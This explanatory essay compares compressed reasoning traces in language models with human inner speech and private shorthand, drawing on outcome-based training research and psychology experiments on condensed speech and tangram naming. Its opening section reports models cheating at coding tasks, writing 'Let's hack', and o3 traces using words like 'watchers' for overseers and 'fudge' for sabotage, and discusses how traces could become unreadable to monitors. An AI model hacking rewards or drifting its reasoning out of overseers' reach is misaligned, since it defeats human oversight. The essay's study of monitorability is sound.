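# Human inner speech and expert shorthand as analogies for compressed model reasoning

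## What is being compared, and what would each answer predict?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many such models now write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If a user asks what twelve pens cost at three for £2, the model might first write the trace "12 pens is 4 lots of 3, and 4 × 2 = 8" and then give its answer, £8.

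Some reasoning traces contain clipped phrases, jargon that no textbook contains, or strings of words with no evident sense. To explain them, people compare them to inner speech or to private notation. Inner speech is the experience of talking silently to oneself, and it can shrink to a few fragments. Private notation is the signs, abbreviations and odd word uses that experts adopt for their own notes. These comparisons have led people to opposite conclusions about compressed reasoning, meaning traces that use fewer or denser signs for what ordinary prose would spell out. Some hold that it stays readable to an outsider who makes the effort. Others hold that thought without an audience drifts away from shared language.

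### How a reward for the answer shapes the text before it

The trace is part of the model's computation. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence while it computes a single token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and use them in later steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes the trace as a form of working memory. It serves the same purpose as paper does for someone multiplying two four-digit numbers.

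Developers can train this text by grading each step (process-based feedback) or only the final result (outcome-based feedback). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school arithmetic. In the simplest outcome-based set-up, a model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers discarded those with a wrong final answer, and the model trained further on the rest. It then got 23.5% of final answers wrong, about the same as a model trained on human-written solutions (22.3%). Among problems with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces and 11.4% of the other model's. The annotators disagreed often enough that the ranges around those two figures overlap, but the results show that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct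 steps.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for its final result and does not grade the reasoning that led there. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed recipe for it, which produced a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. One rule checks whether the final answer is correct. Another checks that the attempt keeps its reasoning between a pair of markers, and no rule looks at what stands between them. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

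score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all sixteen attempts use the markers properly and four reach the right answer. Those four score about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of the four, including the trace, more probable and the whole text of the twelve less probable. If one successful attempt reasoned in tidy English and another in fragments that only this model could use, training reinforces both equally.

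Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the point formally. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the kind in which a program can check the answer.) Call the question x, the trace z and the answer y. Training of this kind raises the probability of the correct answer, which is a sum over every trace the model might write:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

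The first factor is the probability of a given trace, and the second is the probability of the right answer given that trace. Any trace is acceptable if the second factor is high. From this they prove that training can move a model arbitrarily far from human language without ever lowering its expected reward, whereas training on a fixed set of example traces keeps the distance below a finite limit. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that the reward permits drift, not that drift will happen.

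Other factors do keep the text close to ordinary language. The model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and the same network that writes the trace also writes answers for people to read. DeepSeek's recipe also penalizes the model for straying from a reference copy of itself. The penalty is weak, though. Its weight was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the reference moved along with the model. R1-Zero's developers described its output as having poor readability, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace.

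DeepSeek's model also wrote more as training went on. A reward for correct answers does not by itself favour short traces. The pressure to shorten them comes chiefly from the cost of each extra token and from the length penalties that some developers add. DeepSeek's choice of reward is not unusual. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the reward in prominent published recipes as primarily outcome-based, and cites Kimi K1.5, from another Chinese developer, as a second case. Unpublished recipes may differ.

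This matters for monitors, the people or models that read reasoning traces to catch errors or misconduct. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that flags suspicious traces so that someone can block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. Models have made this easier than one might expect by writing lines such as "Let's hack" in the trace before hacking. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* recounts a test of a coding model that sometimes cheated at its tasks. Researchers caught about 60% of the most widespread tricks when they looked only at the code, and 95% when they also read the trace. Hard tasks require models to write out some of their reasoning, so a plan that needs long reasoning should leave evidence in the trace. But that evidence is useless if the tokens have taken on meanings that nobody else can decode. Korbak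 and colleagues raised that possibility but thought it did not describe the models of 2025. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) follows them in treating the readable trace as a matter of "good fortune rather than inevitability".

### What "unreadable" can mean

Researchers have not agreed on what readability means. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that earlier researchers variously tested whether a person could follow a trace, whether an AI judge found meaningless text in it, and whether a weak checker could spot bad answers. It helps to distinguish legibility, which is how easily a given reader can follow a text as it stands, from recoverability, which is whether a reader other than the writer can work out its meaning with effort.

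A trace can be hard to read and still contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score these two properties separately, as legibility and coverage. They score legibility from 0 to 4 by how readable the trace is to the person who typed the question, so a flawless Chinese trace in reply to an English question gets a 0. The same trace can get full marks for coverage once someone translates it.

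People also use "unreadable" for at least three conditions that call for different remedies.

The simplest case is abbreviation, where the writer leaves out words that a reader with the right background can put back. For example, someone who knows a little mathematics can expand the invented line "n even → done; n odd: try n+1, same arg" into full sentences.

Familiar words can also gradually take on new meanings while keeping their spelling, which is called semantic drift. For example, over many thousands of training problems, "kettle" might come to stand for a stored result and "garden" for the full calculation, so that a model writes "The kettle is warm, so skip the garden." The sentence is grammatical and every word is in the dictionary, but a reader could recover its meaning only by seeing the words in many settings or by finding a place where the model uses the old and new terms side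 by side.

The last case is filler that carries no meaning, such as "so we so we vantage craft craft, so we." No amount of study would let a reader interpret it. One test is to delete the words and see whether the model's answer changes. But a changed answer would not prove that the words meant something, because extra tokens give a transformer extra computation, which could help the model even if the tokens carry no message.

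Real traces are harder to sort than invented ones. A much-quoted line from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, contains the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The repetition looks like filler, but *On Thinkish* also reports that in o3's traces "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage, while "illusions" seems to change meaning with context. A reader new to these traces cannot tell which words in the line are meaningful and which are filler.

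### Three levels of recovery

"Can an outsider read it?" is still too coarse a question, since a reader can succeed in part. Here is an invented line from a maintenance engineer's notebook:

*P2 hot again → brg not seal, cf Tues*

At the first level, the reader works out what each sign means. "P2" is the second pump, "brg" is a bearing, the arrow means "so", and "cf" means "compare". Someone who doesn't know the plant might take "P2" for page 2 or priority 2.

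At the second level, the reader recovers the content of the signs: the second pump has overheated again, so the bearing needs replacing, not the seal, and Tuesday's entry is the one to consult.

The third level is the reasoning that led from one statement to the next, here from the hot pump to the bearing. Perhaps the engineer changed the seal on Tuesday and the heat came back. Perhaps he opened the pump on Tuesday and saw that the seal was sound. Or perhaps there was no spare seal in the store, and the bearing was what he had. All three explanations fit the line, and only Tuesday's entry could show which is right, if it is detailed enough.

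Abbreviation mostly causes problems at the first level, where the reader at least knows that something is missing. New senses cause problems at the second. If "hot" in this notebook had come to mean "noisy", the stranger would identify every sign, read a sensible sentence about temperature, and have no warning that this reading was wrong. Drift in meaning is therefore a harder problem for a monitor than abbreviation, even though the text looks easier to read.

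At the third level, experts in particular can mistake reconstruction for recovery. An experienced mechanic can supply a good reason for replacing the bearing whether or not it was the engineer's reason. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants the pump to run, but a monitor needs to establish how this writer got from the symptom to the decision. A reader skilled enough to repair a bad argument may never notice that it was bad. This could happen with the arithmetic traces that Uesato and colleagues collected, in which faulty steps precede correct answers.

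### Two conclusions and their predictions

*On Thinkish* makes the case for divergence by comparing reasoning traces with spoken language. Speakers constantly shorten and blur their words, but they have to stop where listeners would no longer understand them. Even with that limit, English changed so much in a thousand years that a modern reader cannot follow King Alfred's prose. A reasoning trace has no listener whose confusion matters, so the limit is missing. A comment under the same essay makes the opposite case: if the odd text means something to the model, then perhaps a second copy of the model could translate it, or researchers could train another model to do so. The comparison with private notes does not settle the question. In a forum dispute under *the unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter likened such traces to "my shorthand" rather than an alien language, but added that probably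 nobody else could read the shorthand.

Both positions become testable once they say who should fail, at what, and when.

If compressed reasoning stays recoverable, readers should recover more of it when they know the subject, have a week rather than a minute, or can see the whole record rather than a single page. Other models should be able to recover it too, including models from other developers that never shared the writer's training. The claim needs some limit on effort, because otherwise its defender could always ask for another week and no failure could count against it. It would be in doubt if specialists with ample time and the full record did no better than casual readers. Failure to interpret pure filler should not count against it, because filler contains no reasoning to recover.

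If private thought diverges, strangers should fail to understand notes that a person wrote without an audience, but do better with what the same person wrote for others on the same subject. They should also fail more the longer the writer has worked alone, so readers who could follow notebooks from the first year should be unable to follow those from the twentieth. Two writers who started from the same training should become hard for each other to read. If strangers found a writer's late notes as easy to read as the early ones, that would be evidence against divergence.

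The two sets of predictions can be hard to test separately, because a writer who works alone for longer may drift further from ordinary usage but also leaves more pages, which optimists expect to help the reader. A fair test would give outsiders equal amounts of early and late material and then, as a separate step, everything in between. Someone who reads a notebook from the beginning may pick up each new usage as it appears and never get lost. Both camps would then be partly right, because the notes would have drifted but a patient reader could still follow them.

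For a model, the meaning of "longer alone" is less clear. It could mean a longer trace, with the text getting stranger towards the end. It could also mean more outcome-based training, since that is when writing habits change, and a reader would then have to compare traces from early and late versions of the same model. Sullivan and Koller tested a similar prediction. They trained the same small model five times on the same problems, changing only the random seed, and had each run guess the others' answers from partial traces with the question removed. In two of the three model types, runs trained on outcomes were worse at guessing one another's answers than runs trained on written solutions. Those models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people worry about.

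## How condensed is human inner speech, and is it still language?

Nobody can record inner speech, so psychologists infer its form from people's behaviour or reports. Their estimates of how condensed it is differ widely. The idea that it shrinks to fragments comes largely from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who reached it by listening to children.

### From conversation to silent speech

Small children often talk aloud to themselves while they play or work at a puzzle, a habit psychologists now call private speech. In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget saw it as a failure to adapt to listeners, which children outgrow. The American behaviourist John B. Watson thought that speech to oneself simply gets quieter, first becoming a whisper and then silent thought. Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech* (also translated as *Thought and Language*), rejected both views. In his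 account, children first use language with other people, then talk aloud to themselves to guide their own actions, and finally do so silently.

Private speech changes in form before it becomes silent. Vygotsky found little difference between three-year-olds' private speech and their talk to others. By seven, the two differed in almost every feature of structure and function, and children talked to themselves aloud much less. He compared this decline to a child no longer counting on their fingers, which doesn't mean the child has stopped counting.

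Vygotsky tested his view against Piaget's by taking away children's listeners. If private speech were speech that a child had failed to adapt to other people, it should increase when there was no one to adapt it to. Vygotsky placed children among deaf children, or among children who spoke another language, so that they could not expect to be understood. Most stopped talking to themselves, and the rest talked to themselves about an eighth as much as before. Seating children alone or among strangers reduced their private speech to about a sixth. A loud orchestra, a seat far from the others or an order to whisper reduced it to about a fifth. Vygotsky concluded that these children had not yet separated speech for themselves from speech for others, and still needed to feel that someone understood them.

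In *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) reviewed the research that followed. It supports much of this account, although private speech lasts well into the school years and often into adulthood. They describe a later experiment in which three- and four-year-olds worked on a new sorting task, either alone or with another person in the room. The children gave clear running commentaries more often when someone else was there, but mumbled and incomplete remarks were about as common either way. This suggests that fragments are not an immediate response to being alone, though the experiment did not test whether speech changes over years without a listener.

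### What the speaker leaves out

Vygotsky thought that speech to oneself drops the subject of the sentence. When people waiting for the B tram see it, they say "It's coming", or just "B", rather than "The B tram, which we have all been waiting for, is coming", because everyone already knows the subject. Someone talking to themselves always knows the subject, so Vygotsky concluded that inner speech consists entirely of predicates, the part of a sentence that says something about the subject.

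His best-known illustration is a scene from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. Levin, whose marriage proposal Kitty once refused, tells her he has long wanted to ask her one thing. He writes in chalk only the first letters of the words in his question, which in English would be W Y A M I C B D T M N O T. Kitty reads them as "When you answered me, 'It cannot be,' did that mean never or then?" She writes back I C N A O T, for "I could not answer otherwise then", and he understands.

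The letters do not determine the sentence, since "While you ate my ice cream, Bob drank the milk, not our tea" has the same initials. Kitty can rule out that sentence and many others because she already knows nearly everything in Levin's question. She remembers refusing him and the words she used. She can see that he still thinks about it, and he has told her that a question is coming. The letters therefore need to convey little more than the choice between "never" and "then". The pair can also check as they go, as when Levin points to the N and asks which word it stands for.

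Even so, the method fails once, when Levin can read every letter of a later reply Kitty chalks but cannot work out the words. He learns what he needs to know from her eyes, which a stranger who found only the chalk marks could not have done. The scene is fiction, though Vygotsky points out that Tolstoy took it from his own courtship. It is a good anecdote about shared knowledge, but it doesn't measure how well couples decode initials.

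Vygotsky used the scene to illustrate what happens all the time in inner speech. Levin and Kitty have unusually rich common ground, the knowledge that writer and reader share and can each rely on. A person talking silently to themselves has all of that common ground, so in his view the words can shrink almost to nothing. He cites a 1905 study in which twelve-year-olds thought of a French sentence about the beauty of the Swiss mountains as a string of initial letters, with the vague outline of some hills behind it.

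Vygotsky also thought that the remaining words change in content. He distinguished a word's meaning, the stable part a dictionary can give, from its sense, which is everything the word brings to mind for a person in a particular context. The title of Gogol's *Dead Souls* at first refers to serfs who have died but remain on the official lists, so their owners can still sell them. By the end of the book it also covers the living characters, who are dead in spirit. Vygotsky held that sense outweighs meaning throughout inner speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of "interview", which names an appointment but may also carry a person's worry about it, hopes for the future and the need to prepare. Vygotsky also noticed that children increasingly fused several words into one as their private speech approached silence.

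These changes would cause an outside reader different problems. Someone who can see what a child is doing can often supply the missing subject of the child's remarks, but private sense is harder to supply. A reader of Gogol can learn it from the whole novel, while most people's private words come with no such text. But sense mostly adds to a word's ordinary meaning without replacing it, so "interview" in someone's head still refers to an interview. That is milder than semantic drift, though Vygotsky accepted that a sense can also separate from its word and attach to another.

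Vygotsky's own notes offer a small illustration. Maidansky (2021), in *Book Review*, discusses a published selection of those he wrote to sort out his ideas for himself. The editors managed to explain almost all the allusions and hidden quotations, but Maidansky finds the logic of the fragments often extremely difficult to see.

Vygotsky extrapolated part of this account from what he observed in children. They dropped more and more grammatical subjects from their private speech for as long as he could hear it, and he assumed that the trend continued after the speech became silent, until only predicates remained. But the trend might have stopped or reversed once he could no longer hear it, and he also generalized from children to everyone.

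Vygotsky's definition of inner speech also contains a tension. He insisted that it "still remains speech", that is, thought connected with words, but added that it is to a large extent "thinking in pure meanings". If it is speech, an outsider could in principle decode it, but the nearer it comes to pure meaning, the less there is to decode.

### A scale with two ends

Charles Fernyhough, a British psychologist, treated Vygotsky's end point, condensed inner speech, as one end of a scale. At the other end is expanded inner speech, which keeps the sound and turn-taking of a conversation. According to Geva and Fernyhough (2019), *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, inner speech towards the condensed end loses its sound, intonation, full syntax and any plan for moving the mouth, and its word meanings may become more personal. Fernyhough proposed that adults' inner speech is condensed by default and expands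 under stress or mental challenge. Someone looking for their keys might begin with little more than "coat", then, after finding three pockets empty, think "Right, I came in, I put the shopping down, and then where did I go?"

Several experiments fit this proposal, though most of them measure expansion only indirectly. In one that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, participants listened to a conversation between a fast speaker and a slow one, then read passages attributed to each speaker. When the text was easy, people reading aloud took longer over the slow speaker's passages, but people reading silently did not. When the text was difficult, silent readers also took longer over the slow speaker's passages, as if they had begun to hear the voice. Readers who reported vivid imagery showed this effect even with easy texts.

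Another experiment, by Miyake and colleagues, tested abbreviations similar to Levin's initials. Participants switched between two kinds of judgment, and a cue told them which to make next. The cue was either a whole word, such as SHAPE, or only its first letter. Some of the time, participants also had to say irrelevant words, a technique called articulatory suppression, which interferes with inner speech. Suppression slowed switching when the cue was a single letter but not when it was the whole word. The researchers concluded that people use inner speech to fill out an abbreviated cue.

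*The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children* (Vissers, Tomas and Law, 2020) cites physical evidence from the Russian psychologist Sokolov, who measured tension in the speech muscles of adults and children as they worked on various tasks. The tension rose when a task was demanding and unfamiliar. Vissers and colleagues also say that inner speech becomes more abbreviated as a task becomes routine. Muscle tension shows that someone has come closer to speaking, but not whether their inner speech has changed from fragments to sentences.

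In a series of experiments on switching between arithmetic rules, suppressing inner speech slowed people down, but no more on harder problems than on easier ones. It slowed them much less when the display showed which rule to apply. Difficulty may therefore be too broad an explanation for why people spell things out to themselves. They seem to do it when they need information that is not in front of them.

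If model reasoning followed the same pattern, traces would be condensed during routine steps and fuller at the hard ones, where a readable trace would be most useful to a monitor. But people expand their inner speech only until they understand their own thought, and a stranger may need much more.

Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, describe inner speech along three dimensions, including condensation, which they explain by where speech production stops. A speaker first plans a message, then finds words and grammar for it, then plans the mouth movements, and finally moves. Stopping after the first stage leaves a message with no sentence, stopping just before the movement leaves a complete sentence in an inner voice, and stopping in between leaves partly condensed forms.

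Their second dimension, dialogality, covers whether a person holds a monologue in their own voice, imitates someone else's, or imagines a whole conversation. The third, intentionality, separates deliberate inner speech, such as repeating a phone number to remember it, from inner speech that occurs while the mind wanders. Grandchamp and colleagues suspect that full sentences are more common in deliberate speech but acknowledge reports of audible, expanded speech during mind wandering.

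This arrangement lets Grandchamp and colleagues reconcile two schools of research, one holding that inner speech is an abbreviation of ordinary speech and the other that it is a complete simulation of it without the movement. The two can both be right about different moments. Grandchamp and colleagues also argue that people check inner speech less strictly than speech aloud, because only they have to understand it. People can blur words and even get them wrong as long as they keep the meaning.

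The team tested the model by scanning participants' brains, and found that activity differed between deliberate inner speech and mind wandering that included inner speech. They suggest that condensation explains part of the difference. But they designed the study around the model's other two dimensions and looked at condensation only informally, so the scans do not show how condensed anyone's inner speech was.

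### How often is it condensed?

The Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire has 18 items about the form and quality of people's inner speech. Two samples of university students completed it, and analysis of their answers produced four groups of items. On the items about condensed speech, meaning abbreviated or fragmentary speech, 36.1% of responses indicated at least some experience of it, compared with 77.2% for inner dialogue and 82.5% for speech used to judge or motivate oneself. A third student sample gave very similar frequencies.

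Those numbers seem to conflict with the claim that condensed speech is the default, but they may reflect which inner speech people notice. People answering a questionnaire make a general judgment about their own minds, and a full sentence such as "You idiot, you've missed the train" is easier to remember than half a word. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that results from different inner speech questionnaires often agree only weakly, so the wording probably affects the answers too.

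The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt tried to avoid relying on people's general judgments about their own thinking. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments. They note down what was in their mind just before the beep, and later go through the notes in a long interview that discourages statements about how they usually think. Inner speech appeared in only about 20–25% of samples. In an earlier study that used beepers with a short questionnaire, students reported an interior monologue about three-quarters of the time. The difference suggests that the form of questioning has a large effect on the answer.

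Hurlburt's participants also described inner speech that generally came in complete sentences, in their own voice, with the same kinds of words and the same rhythm as when they spoke aloud. This is very different from the condensed inner speech Vygotsky described. If these reports are accurate, someone who overheard the participants' inner speech could have followed most of it about as well as one side of a phone call.

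One criticism of the method is that repeated interviews may change the experiences people report, or teach them what sort of report the interviewer wants. Vissers and colleagues make the more basic objection that questionnaires and beepers both depend on what people consciously remember, while condensed speech is, in their view, largely unconscious. If so, both methods detect expanded inner speech and miss the condensed kind.

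This could explain why condensed speech seems rare in the reports. But if people cannot notice condensed speech, their reports are not evidence for or against the claim that it is the default, and testing that claim requires another kind of evidence.

Slips of the tongue provide some evidence that inner speech is condensed. Oppenheim and Dell asked people to recite tongue-twisters, either aloud or silently, and to report their mistakes. When people spoke aloud, their slips tended to produce real words, so "reef" turned into "leaf" more readily than "wreath" turned into "leath". They also tended to swap similar sounds, so "reef" became "leaf" more often than it became "beef". In silent speech, only the preference for real words appeared. Oppenheim and Dell concluded that silent speech contains words but little detail about their sounds.

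Corley and colleagues then ran similar experiments and found the preference for similar sounds in silent speech too. A further experiment by Oppenheim and Dell may explain the disagreement. Participants showed the preference when they silently mouthed the words, but not when they kept their mouths still. So the amount of sound in inner speech may depend on how close a person comes to articulating it. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough observe that even if people fail to notice some of their silent slips, that would not explain why mouthing the words restores the preference.

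Eye movements provide evidence that does not rely on self-reports. Researchers gave limericks to readers from the north and south of England, whose accents differ on whether "mass" rhymes with "glass". Readers' eye movements faltered when a limerick failed to rhyme in their own accent, which would be unlikely if silent reading involved no sound.

Brain recordings are more ambiguous. Stephan, Saalbach and Rossi (2020), in *The Brain Differentially Prepares Inner and Overt Speech Production*, recorded electrical brain activity in 46 German speakers while they named pictures silently or aloud. In the model of speech production they used, the brain retrieves and arranges a word's sounds from about 275 milliseconds after the picture appears, and starts working out the details of pronunciation at about 455. If silent speech lacked only movement, brain activity in the two conditions should differ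 late. It differed between 300 and 500 milliseconds, which is consistent with a less detailed representation of sound in silent speech. But it also differed before any picture had appeared, when participants knew only whether they were about to speak or stay silent. Stephan and colleagues therefore think that the effort of holding speech back contributes to the difference.

All these experiments concern how much sound inner speech contains. Every participant had a fixed text to recite or read, or a single picture to name, and so had no opportunity to drop the subject of a sentence or give a word a private meaning. Dropped words and private meanings would stop a stranger from understanding a transcript of inner speech, but blurred sounds would not, because they would not show up in writing.

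Measuring the speed of inner speech might give a closer estimate of how many words it contains. If people think something silently much faster than they could say it, they are probably leaving words out. Grandchamp and colleagues cite rate experiments as evidence of condensation, but also note a conflicting result. Any such estimate requires deciding how many words a fragment stands for, and people who spell out a fragment afterwards may add words that weren't in the original thought.

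### Thought without words

About three-quarters of Hurlburt's samples contained no inner speech. Some of these contained images or bodily sensations. Others contained what he calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words, pictures or other symbols. For example, a person might wonder whether the shop has closed without finding the word "shop" or any image of it in their mind.

Some theorists whom Grandchamp and colleagues cite treat unsymbolized thinking as the most condensed form of inner speech. Unsymbolized thinking could equally be a kind of thought that never involved speech. Hurlburt's method cannot distinguish these possibilities, because people would give the same report in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to decode private thought, because a condensed sentence was once a full sentence or could readily become one, while a thought that was never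 verbal has no wording to restore.

Suppression experiments test whether reasoning depends on inner speech by keeping people's mouths busy while they reason. If it does, this should impair reasoning more than an equally distracting task without words. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough found little sign that logic needs inner speech. Verbal interference generally harmed reasoning from premises no more than tapping out a spatial pattern did. On puzzles in which people complete a grid of figures, repeating numbers had no specific effect, while counting backwards, which demands attention, slowed people down. People who said they reasoned in words did not reliably reason better or worse than people who said they reasoned in pictures.

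Vissers and colleagues point out that suppression cannot distinguish between the effects of expanded and condensed speech. Keeping the mouth busy blocks articulation, which condensed speech supposedly lacks. The experiments therefore make it doubtful that people need an inner voice to reason, but they are much weaker evidence against the use of language without inner sound.

Although people need not do all their thinking in language, inner speech seems to help in other tasks. Suppressing it makes people slower at switching between rules, and in one experiment it made them worse at sorting pictures by a single feature, such as colour, while ignoring shape. Adults who had to repeat speech as they heard it did worse at working out what someone with a false belief would do, although a later study found that the same interference also disrupted reasoning about mechanical events. Words may help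 in these tasks by letting people hold on to a rule or label while their attention is elsewhere.

Psychologists once assumed that deaf people lacked the language needed for abstract thought. Research from the 1960s onwards showed that they could reason abstractly without words, and also drew attention to the richness of sign languages. Abstract reasoning by deaf people who sign therefore shows that thought does not need speech, but it leaves open whether thought needs language, since sign languages are languages too.

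Aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, may offer a clearer test of whether people need language to solve problems. Patients who can still solve problems would show that they don't, but only if they have lost their inner language as well as their ability to speak and understand sentences. Vissers and colleagues report that some patients keep their inner speech in better condition than their speech aloud, while others show the reverse, and Geva and Fernyhough describe the same split. A patient who cannot speak may therefore still talk silently. Vissers and colleagues also report that people with aphasia rely less on inner speech during mental tasks than other adults do, which suggests that they have other ways to do them.

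Some people without such a brain injury also report little or no inner speech. Hurlburt and colleagues interviewed three adults with Asperger syndrome, a form of autism, about their inner experience. None described any inner speech, and two reported only visual experience. The study had just three participants and relied on their descriptions of their own minds, so it shows little more than that such reports exist.

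Experiments with autistic children suggest that doing without inner speech has disadvantages. Most people remember pictures better than words, probably because they store a picture both as an image and as a name that they say to themselves. Autistic children could still do the memory task, but they gained less from pictures than other children did. Suppressing inner speech also didn't affect their recall, which suggests that they hadn't been using it to begin with. A related experiment found that suppression impaired planning in typical adolescents but not in autistic ones, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

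On this evidence, even a perfect transcript of someone's inner speech would be an incomplete record of how they reached a conclusion. A reader might understand every statement and still find gaps where the person had pictured something or simply seen the answer. Rereading the transcript would not fill those gaps, because those steps were never in words.

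## How well can strangers read messages that people wrote for themselves?

Researchers can't show one person's inner speech to another, but they can test how well strangers understand messages that people wrote for themselves. Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer (1968), in *"Inner Speech" and "External Speech"*, did this with descriptions of colours, and Fussell and Krauss (1989) did it with descriptions of abstract figures. Some participants described an item so that they could identify it themselves later, and others described it for another person. Readers then tried to identify the item from the description. They did best with their own descriptions, next best with those other people had written for someone else, and worst with those other people had written for private use.

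Strangers therefore understand private messages less well than the writers do, as the argument for divergence predicts. The writers' advantage is harder to interpret, because it reflects both shared usage and memory. Suppose someone labels a greenish blue "Aunt Jo's kitchen". They can find the colour again because they know the kitchen, and perhaps also because they remember choosing the label. A stranger has neither the knowledge nor the memory, but would manage well enough with "sea green", which the same person might have written instead.

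A single short description also cannot show how a person's shorthand changes with use. To study that, psychologists have mostly watched two people name the same things repeatedly. The shorthand comes from a pair rather than one person alone, but researchers can trace its development from the first word, and they have since shown it to strangers.

### How partners shorten a description

Krauss and his colleagues devised the method in the 1960s. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) used a version in which two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract silhouette made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. The researchers then shuffled the cards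 and the pair started again, for six rounds in all. The eight pairs needed about 25 minutes each and misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with the steepest fall between the first two rounds. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the end called it "the ice skater".

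The fall from 41 to 8 overstates how far the descriptions themselves shrank. It counts everything the director said about a figure, including false starts and answers to the matcher, and the pairs soon needed much less of both:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures settled by one description and a simple acceptance | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Figures for which the matcher sought more detail | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
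| Speakers' corrections of their own words, all pairs together | 85 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The phrases used in later rounds also depended less on which cards were left. In any round, the last figure should need fewer words than the first, because the matcher has only one card left to place. In round one, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each successive figure. By round six, the drop was only 0.4 words. If directors had been saying just enough to rule out the remaining cards, the drop should have stayed the same. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs had come to rely on descriptions they had already accepted. "The ice skater" had become something like a name, which a person learns from earlier use.

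Such names work only between people with the right common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, use the term grounding for how two people build it, by establishing that they have understood each other before they move on. Their example is a man who says "my dogs" and means his feet. The phrase is useless until his listener believes he means his feet and he believes she has understood. Tolstoy's Levin and Kitty had most of their common ground before they picked up the chalk, whereas the students had to build theirs from nothing. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, describe a pair that used 54 words for a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and 4 in the sixth. A stranger who saw only the last four words would have missed the earlier conversation that gave them their meaning.

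In these conversations the matcher could interrupt the director at any point. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher made a doubtful noise, and the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this with what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker chooses words as if for a distant reader and gets no reply. Someone reading another person's notebook is like that distant reader, except that the writer did not have them in mind.

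### Does anyone compress without a partner?

The tangram pairs shortened their wording while a partner kept confirming that the shorter version worked. If shortening depends on that confirmation, people using language alone might not compress it at all. That would weaken the case for divergence, which rests on the assumption that people shorten and alter their words when nobody is there to stop them.

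Early experiments gave different results on whether speakers shorten their descriptions without feedback. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that in Krauss and Weinheimer's first study, from 1964, speakers did so only if the listener could talk back. Catchpole's doctoral thesis, *Interaction in dialogue* (2006), describes a 1966 study by the same pair in which speakers used fewer words with each repetition even without feedback. The effect was strongest when their partner could respond and they also received encouraging reports of their partner's success. The results suggest that repetition shortens speech a little and a responsive partner shortens it much more. Because the strongest condition combined replies with reports of success, it can't show the effect of those reports alone, which would be the closest case to outcome-based training.

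The evidence from drawings is clearer. In *Foundations of representation* (2007), Garrod, Fay and colleagues had pairs play a game like Pictionary, in which one person draws a concept and the other identifies it. The pairs used a shared whiteboard, could not speak or use letters or numbers, and saw the same concepts repeatedly. In an invented example, a pair might first draw a museum as a building with steps, columns and a dinosaur inside, and eventually draw only the curve of the dinosaur's back. An outsider would take that curve for a hill, but the pair would still recognize the museum because they remember the details the drawing now leaves out.

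Their first experiment showed that this change from picture to symbol required feedback and interaction between the two people, and that repetition alone could not explain it. In *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, Fay, Garrod and colleagues likewise found that the more partners interacted, the more they refined their drawings and the less the drawings resembled what they stood for. In *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, Simon Garrod compared the ordinary game with a version based on iterated learning, in which people learn signs from earlier people's drawings instead of working them out together. The drawings in that version did not become systematically simpler.

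These results count against the idea that signs become simpler through repeated use alone. They are weaker evidence about notes to oneself, because players still had to make drawings that someone else could identify. A player who gets no reply can't tell whether the curved line would be enough and so has good reason to keep the columns, whereas people drawing for themselves know at once whether they recognize the line. The missing experiment would have people repeatedly draw the same concepts only for themselves, then show strangers the first and last drawings.

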